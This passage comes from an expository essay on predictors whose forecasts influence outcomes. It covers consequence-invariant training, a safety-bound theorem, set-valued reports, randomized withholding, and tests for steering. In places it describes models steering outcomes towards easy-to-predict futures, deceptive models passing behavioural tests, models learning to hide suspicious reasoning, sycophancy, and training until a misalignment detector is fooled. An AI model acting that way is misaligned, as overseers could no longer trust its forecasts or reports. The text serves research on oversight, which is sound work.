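Bengio and colleagues point out that the predictor can still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The last row shows that it can also drive the counter far from 0, as long as chance decides the direction. The symmetry therefore would not help if being far from 0 in either direction were harmful.

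More symmetries would give more protection. In a second example, the positions form a ring and a random offset shifts the counter after the predictor's release. This makes all positions equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't drive the counter to any particular one. But real events seldom have such symmetries. "Run" and "no run" can't be swapped, for example, because the past has already made one more likely than the other. The finer random events that help decide whether a run occurs do have permitted relabellings, but Bengio and colleagues leave open how much steering these rule out in practice.

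The symmetry also doesn't restrict the scaffold. Every forecast between 25 and 75 per cent meets the consistency condition, so a scaffold instructed to avoid positions on the left would release 75 per cent every time.

### The safety bound

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor gives a 30 per cent chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance of harm would be 1 per cent without the answer, releasing it would raise the log-odds from −4.6 to −0.8, and the scaffold would withhold it under any reasonable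 threshold.

This guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that understated them could get dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a fixed limit over the whole period of use. Their theorem concerns the probability that training has produced such a predictor by step t:

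νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal loss. Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialised predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. At step t, the dangerous fraction in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a trillion, and training multiplies the fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply the fraction by a trillion, the bound would be useless because it would equal 1.

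| Statement | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if C_bad is finite | Proved |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued |
| Training does not concentrate on the dangerous ones | Argued |
| A system that used the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes within a single network are often related. A predictor that had wrongly learned to treat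 gently worded messages as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one error. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the estimate can break down if harmful errors are of a kind that barely changes the loss.

The argument for expecting C_bad to be small is that training receives no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation with something it does measure. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from consequence-invariance, and the limit on C_bad is a separate requirement of the theorem.

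Neither factor can be computed directly. A random network practically never predicts as well as a trained one, so sampling random networks won't reveal how many of the accurate ones are dangerous. Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by searching a band and finding many, but a search that found none would not confirm it.

The assumption about the exact posterior also needs checking, because small risks can add up. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases accumulate, the chance of harm rises from 1 per cent to 60 per cent, although no single answer looked alarming. The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

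The argument for rarity covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It fits a bank run badly, since one wrong forecast on a front page could start one. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the interaction of several predictors, such as two newspapers' oracles whose forecasts affect each other's outcomes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

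### Feedback from one training run to the next

Events after a release cannot change the data within one training run. But Bengio and colleagues allow a later run to use a larger dataset that includes those events as ordinary observations, which brings back a feedback loop across runs.

Suppose the first run learns correctly that 5 per cent of banks suffer runs when no forecast appears, but underestimates how strongly depositors react. It estimates the chance of a bank run after a forecast of q as 0.05 + 0.2q, when the true chance is 0.05 + 0.6q. The scaffold releases 6.25 per cent, the answer consistent with that estimate, and 8.75 per cent of banks suffer runs. A passive learner with recent data would conclude that the constant rate is now 8.75 per cent. A predictor that models the release as an intervention can attribute the extra 3.75 points to the forecast. If it assumes the effect is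 linear, it gets the right slope, 3.75/6.25 = 0.6, and the second run's answer is the correct 12.5 per cent.

The loop can therefore help the predictor learn about its own influence. But the correction fails if something else changed between the runs, such as banks becoming riskier for other reasons. With a more complicated curve, the new data would only show how depositors react to values near those the scaffold had released. If depositors react strongly enough, repeated retraining can fail to converge (*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, 2026).

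This feedback would become steering if the developers compared predictors by how well their released forecasts had turned out. Bengio and colleagues rule out such comparisons for future predictors as well as for versions within a training run. To comply, a company would have to control how it chooses designs as well as how its training code works. If it drops one design because the forecasts did badly in use and copies another because they did well, it is selecting for consequences, like the developers who kept the copy that always forecast no bank run. The company could compare designs on answers that nobody had read, but it would then learn less about how they perform in use.

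### Checking the property and building the system

It is hard to tell from a predictor's answers whether its training was consequence-invariant. In the random walk, suppose a predictor gives a step to the right a probability of 52 per cent at position 5 and 51 per cent at −5. These forecasts break the mirror symmetry, but the cause may be an ordinary error. Outside toy examples like this one, a tester would first have to find a relabelling that preserves everything the prior implies about how the world works.

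Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to build the property into the loss instead. One candidate loss trains the predictor's beliefs about the past, including causes, on the dataset, and trains its forecasts of consequences to agree with those beliefs. A stop-gradient prevents the forecasts from changing the beliefs. They have not yet worked out whether this satisfies the formal definition.

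The paper sets out requirements for a system but doesn't build one. For instance, it includes no finished algorithm for sorting records into facts and reports. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way, and in November Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig proposes a way for the scaffold to avoid choosing among consistent answers. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, C, determined by a fixed mathematical rule. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after people have read C. The baseline, f(∅), is the chance when the oracle gives no answer.

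An obvious requirement is that f(C) should lie in C. This is too weak. In the bank example, the set containing only 10 per cent passes and so does the set containing only 90 per cent, so somebody would still have to choose. The range from 0 to 100 per cent always passes as well. Heitzig therefore asks for more:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The smaller set C′ represents the part of the answer that a reader acts on. Whichever part readers adopt, the resulting chance must lie in C, and every value in C must result from some part they could adopt.

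Many sets can satisfy this equation, but one of them is contained in all the others. Call the right-hand side F(C). Adding values to C keeps its old subsets and creates new ones, so F(C) never shrinks. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore has a least fixed point, the smallest set with F(C) = C. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this one singles out a particular answer. When f is continuous, the oracle can find this smallest set from below.

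1. Start with the empty set. Its only subset is itself, so F gives the baseline.
2. Apply F to the set that contains only the baseline. This adds the chance that would result from announcing the baseline.
3. Keep applying F, and include any limit that the values approach.

If forecasts don't affect the event, the procedure stops at a single number, the ordinary forecast.

In Heitzig's startup example, where the baseline is 40 per cent, a forecast of 10, 80 or 90 per cent would fulfil itself, though 80 is unstable. He also assumes that vagueness unsettles the founder, so announcing a wide range moves the chance back towards 40 per cent. The smallest set then contains every value from 10 to about 26 per cent and some isolated values up to 40. It excludes 80 and 90 because repeated announcements starting from 40 per cent lead down to 10. A second version of the rule also requires the set to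 contain every self-fulfilling single-number forecast, which gives the whole range from 10 to 90 per cent.

### A range for the bank run

A set with scattered points is awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be unbroken ranges. He proves that, under two assumptions, the answer runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated announcements starting at the baseline would reach. The first assumption is that the chance changes continuously with a single announced number and never falls when that number rises. The second is that the chance after announcing a range lies between the lowest and highest chances after announcing the single numbers in it.

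For the bank with three fixed points, suppose the chance of a run is 30 per cent if the newspaper prints nothing. Announcing 30 per cent lowers the chance to 24.6 per cent, announcing 24.6 lowers it to 19.5, and the sequence continues down towards 10. The oracle therefore reports "10 to 30 per cent". If the chance without a forecast is 70 per cent, the sequence rises towards 90.

| Chance of a run with no forecast | Reported range | Possible chance of a run after the report |
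|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10–30% | 10–24.6% |
| 50% | 10–50% | 10–47.6% |
| 59% | 10–59% | 10–58.8% |
| 61% | 61–90% | 61.2–90% |
| 70% | 70–90% | 71.8–90% |

The rule prevents the oracle from picking 90 per cent over 10 because it prefers that result. But the rule still relies on the predictor's estimates, and if the predictor put the baseline at 61 per cent when it was really 59, the report would change from "10 to 59" to "61 to 90". The rule therefore needs an honest and accurate predictor. Heitzig proposes training one to give a single probability for each hypothetical report, scoring it in the ordinary way, and letting no training signal depend on which set the search selects. He leaves open how the predictor could learn the effects of reports that nobody has released.

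A range also gives readers less information than a single number. When the baseline is 50 per cent, the range goes from a fairly low chance of a bank run up to the baseline, which applies only if readers ignore the report. Oddly, the report is most precise at the least stable point, because a baseline of exactly 60 per cent produces the single number 60.

The assumption about reactions to a range may fail too. Depositors who read "10 to 30 per cent" could take the vagueness as a sign that the bank is hiding something. If 40 per cent of such banks then suffered runs, the reported range would be wrong. Heitzig's startup example breaks this assumption, which is why its smallest set has gaps.

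Even when the method works as intended, publishing the report can do harm. With a baseline of 70 per cent, publishing the range raises the chance of a bank run to at least 71.8 per cent and perhaps to 90. Depositors are then worse off than if the newspaper had printed nothing, even though nobody chose that result. A guardrail would still have to decide whether to release the range. Heitzig suggests that the guardrail could also estimate the harm as a range, and use the upper end to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it or refer the decision to somebody else.

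An editor who wants one number for a headline has to choose it from the range. If the range is 10 to 30 per cent, the choice has little lasting effect, because repeated forecasts starting anywhere in it lead back to 10. If the rule included every self-fulfilling forecast, the range for this bank would be 10 to 90 per cent. The editor's choice would then matter more, because later forecasts could move towards either 10 or 90 depending on the number chosen.

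## What overseers can measure and restrict

Most predictors in use follow none of these designs, so their overseers have to find out what effects the forecasts have. Measuring influence is fairly straightforward where events repeat, but testing for steering is harder. Overseers can also restrict how a forecast's effects feed back to the predictor.

### Withholding forecasts at random

A newspaper can measure the influence of its forecasts by withholding a random share of them and comparing outcomes between the published and withheld cases. It uses the withheld cases only for comparison, whereas the counterfactual oracle's operators hide answers to train it.

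Suppose that 10 per cent of banks suffer runs if their forecast stays in a drawer and 15 per cent do if the newspaper prints it. The number of banks needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A newspaper that covered 20 banks a year would need 68 years. Distinguishing 10 per cent from 11 per cent would take about 14,700 banks in each group.

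If the newspaper withheld only 1 per cent of its forecasts, it would need just 290 withheld cases, but about 29,000 cases in all.

People who go without a forecast lose its benefits. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) estimates that loss for medical risk scores, where withholding scores from some patients also helps hospitals update them. Doctors treat patients with high scores, so a hospital that refits the score to those patients will underestimate the risk of people like them. Refitting it to a random group without scores avoids this. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't substitute for that group.

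One of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' examples is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Using artificial data resembling real patients, they estimated that leaving about 10,300 women without a score would minimize cases over five years. A smaller group would make the next score less accurate, while a larger one would mean more women go without a score. A second method gave an optimum of 13,300, but the expected totals differed by only 8 cases in about 8,170, so the exact size hardly matters. They argue that withholding scores can be the more ethical choice because it confines the harm from inaccuracy to one group, whereas an outdated or biased score is inaccurate for everyone.

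The comparison can miss influence that averages out. If publication raises the chance of a run from 10 to 15 per cent at half the banks and lowers it from 10 to 5 at the other half, the average is 10 per cent whether forecasts are published or withheld. The newspaper can detect this by recording the forecasts it withholds and comparing banks with similar forecasts. It can't do much about depositors at one bank who read the forecast for another.

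The comparison can also be misleading about steering. In the simple bank example, an honest newspaper prints 12.5 per cent, and 12.5 per cent of those banks suffer runs, compared with 5 per cent of the banks whose forecasts it withholds. If a newspaper instead steers the outcome by printing zero to maximise its score, 5 per cent of banks in both groups suffer runs. The comparison therefore makes only the honest newspaper look influential. Overseers can detect the steering from the runs that still happen at banks the newspaper called perfectly safe.

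An experiment on persuasion also shows that the size of an effect is weak evidence of its origin. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared people who talked to an AI the researchers had steered, people who talked to an unsteered AI, and people who used flip cards. On questions of public policy, both AIs changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the AIs. On financial questions, the steered AI strengthened existing beliefs in more people than the unsteered AI did, but it was not significantly better at reversing beliefs or getting people to commit money.

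#### Varying the forecast, or using old records

Withholding some forecasts can show whether giving a forecast changes the outcome, but not how people would react to a different forecast. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning predictions to cases at random while researchers are still collecting training data, then testing whether the outcomes differ. This could detect influence before a model exists. But people would receive made-up predictions, which is hard to justify if the prediction is that a patient will die, and they may react differently to predictions from a model they trust.

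Old records can sometimes replace an experiment. The difficulty is that a forecast is usually calculated from the same facts that affect the outcome. If a lender gives worse forecasts to people with more debt, and they default more often, the records may not show whether the debt or the forecast was responsible. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, identify three situations in which records can separate the two:

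- The predictions contain some randomness.
- The model that made them was overparameterised, meaning more flexible than it needed to be.
- The predictions take only a few distinct values.

Suppose a school labels students "high risk" if their forecast chance of graduating is below 60 per cent. Students at 59 and 61 per cent are nearly alike but get different labels, so a sudden gap in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label. Checking for such a gap requires a record of the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention that a major evaluation of a warning system for high-school dropout tested for such effects.

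### Telling a model that people will follow its answer

Hubinger and colleagues propose a test for whether a model steers the outcomes it predicts. The tester tells the model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The tester then repeats the question, this time saying that people will ignore the answer. A model that favours simple experiments only when told that people will follow its answer may be choosing a future that is easy to predict.

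The forecast may also be honest, since the correct forecast depends on how people will react to it. Researchers who promise to follow an answer are more likely to carry out a simple experiment than a complicated one, which makes a forecast of the simple experiment more accurate.

The tester can tell the two readings apart by stating a reaction function for which an honest model and a score-maximising model would give different numbers. In this table, p is the model's answer.

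| Situation described to the model | Honest answer if people ignore it | Honest answer if people read it | Best quadratic score if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run: 5% with no forecast, 0.05 + 0.6p after one | 5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Bank run: 95% with no forecast, 0.35 + 0.6p after one | 95% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Clear road: 90% with no forecast, 0.9 − 0.4p after one | 90% | 64% | 61% |

In the first two situations, an honest model and a steering model change their answers in opposite directions when they learn that people will read them. The second situation reverses the directions of the first, so a model that just tends to give low numbers would not look like a steering model in both. The road is a poor test because a difference of three percentage points could easily come from an arithmetic mistake.

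When there are several fixed points, the tester can check whether the model's choices among them follow a pattern. For example, the bank has stable fixed points at 5 and 70 per cent, and its mirror image has them at 30 and 95. A model that steers towards predictable outcomes will answer 5 and 95. A model that steers towards fewer bank runs, which people might welcome, will answer 5 and 30. Answers of 70 and 30 would suggest that the model tends to avoid extreme numbers.

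No one seems to have published a run of this test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest experiment is in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and, as a check, Google's Gemini 2.5 transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls, and asked for a score from −1 to 1 for how positive each company's business sentiment was. Some prompts included an extra sentence saying that the score would later help predict the company's share returns.

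With that sentence, the scores predicted returns better, but only for months before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it had no information. The model was apparently adjusting its reading of the transcript to fit what it had learned about later returns. Just asking beforehand whether such scores predict returns had much the same effect. An instruction to avoid hindsight reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

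No score could change past returns, so this isn't steering. But it shows that a model may change its answer just because the prompt mentions a use for it, which is a problem for the follow-or-ignore test. The tester therefore needs a third prompt describing a use that can't affect the outcome, such as a historian reading the forecast ten years later. Only a difference between the model's answers to that prompt and to the one where people follow the answer would be evidence of sensitivity to influence.

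Even then, the test covers only behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a deceptive model could give whatever answers would avoid detection, so a clean result can't rule out deception. They also want the questions to differ from anything in the model's training after pretraining, since developers could otherwise train it to pass. In their related test for side channels, the tester tells the model that printing a certain nonsense string will alter its own computer in its favour, then checks whether it prints the string. These tests barely reduce the model's usefulness, because developers can run them before release without withholding forecasts from anyone.

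### Recording where training data came from

Developers need to know where and when each record originated, and whether its subject had already received a forecast, to find out whether a predictor has influenced its training data. Bengio and colleagues keep the source and date of reports in their dataset. A newspaper's records would also need to include the number it printed for each bank. Developers could then analyse the banks with printed numbers separately and avoid mistaking the effect of the forecasts for a change in the banks themselves.

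Excluding all data recorded after the first model's release would be safer, but it would discard useful data. A lender that released its first model five years ago, for example, could learn only from borrowers from at least five years ago. Labelling the later records keeps them usable, but someone still has to work out how the forecasts affected them.

Labels can't describe data that developers never receive. In the example of the valley weather stations, the records from the 90 remaining stations would all look normal, and the only trace of the model's influence would be the 10 missing stations. Developers therefore also need a list of what people removed, who removed it and whether they did so because of the model's output. Labels on published text also miss claims that people have repeated in their own words.

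Hubinger and colleagues suggest that labels might also help developers find out when a model is predicting another AI rather than a person. If developers tagged model-written text in the training data, they might be able to ask the model which tag belongs on the text it is producing.

### Comparing versions on fixed data

Consequence-invariant training requires developers to compare versions of a predictor on fixed cases, not on each version's results after release. Questions whose forecasts were randomly withheld can supply fresh cases, because nobody reacted to any version's answer.

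Tests on fixed data may not reveal how a model behaves in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the GPT-4o update that flattered users had looked good in tests before its release. Ignoring users' complaints about such a model would be reckless. Developers could withdraw the model, reproduce the fault in a fixed test and use that test to compare replacements. Withdrawing a model over complaints still selects on users' reactions, but much more weakly than promoting whichever version gets the best reactions.

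How developers use a test for steering also matters. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10 of every 100 models are aligned, meaning they do what their developers intend. A test passes 90 per cent of the aligned models and 10 per cent of the misaligned ones. If developers train the models first and then discard those that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If they instead train each model until it passes, training may change the misaligned models just enough to pass, and the chance would stay near 10 per cent.

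Because only 18 in 100 models pass, developers who discard the failures would train between five and six models, on average, for each one they kept. The calculation also assumes that each new attempt is independent, but developers who study which models passed and imitate them are gradually training against the test. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signals of alignment, and that developers should train on some and reserve others for testing. For steering, the follow-or-ignore test is a natural one to reserve, since a model trained on it could easily learn the expected answers.

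### The dilemma of reading logs

Logs are a side channel, but overseers also use them to monitor the predictor. If the engineer at the data centre stopped reading the log, false alarms could no longer lead her to change anything, but she would also miss real alarms and never learn that the predictor had started to raise false ones. If she reads the log and her company rewards models whose logs look healthy, the company will get healthy-looking logs whether or not the models are healthy. Overseers face the same dilemma with the reasoning that language models write out before answering, since penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

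A partial solution is to let people read logs freely but limit how they act on them. The engineer who reads that confidence is low in the valleys could ask for the thermometers to be inspected, and a colleague who hasn't seen the log could use the inspection results to decide whether to drop the stations. A separate program could also calculate the errors at all 100 stations, so that the model doesn't write its own report. That program would miss anything only the model can report, such as its doubts about a forecast whose outcome nobody knows yet.

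Engineers could measure a log's influence by acting on a random half of its minor warnings and comparing the data that follow each half. This takes as many cases as withholding forecasts does, and it means ignoring some true warnings, which makes it unsafe for warnings of a fire.

The main drawback of separating readers from decisions is delay. If a training run goes wrong on a Friday night and the only engineer on duty isn't allowed to change the data, the company could waste a weekend of computing. To avoid this, she could stop the run immediately and leave the choice of what to delete until Monday. *When Predictions Shape Reality* suggests matching safeguards to how strongly a model influences its surroundings and how serious the effects are. By that standard, a second person's approval is justified when a hospital uses a log to help decide which patients' records to train on, but not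 when an engineer uses one only to decide when to restart a printer.
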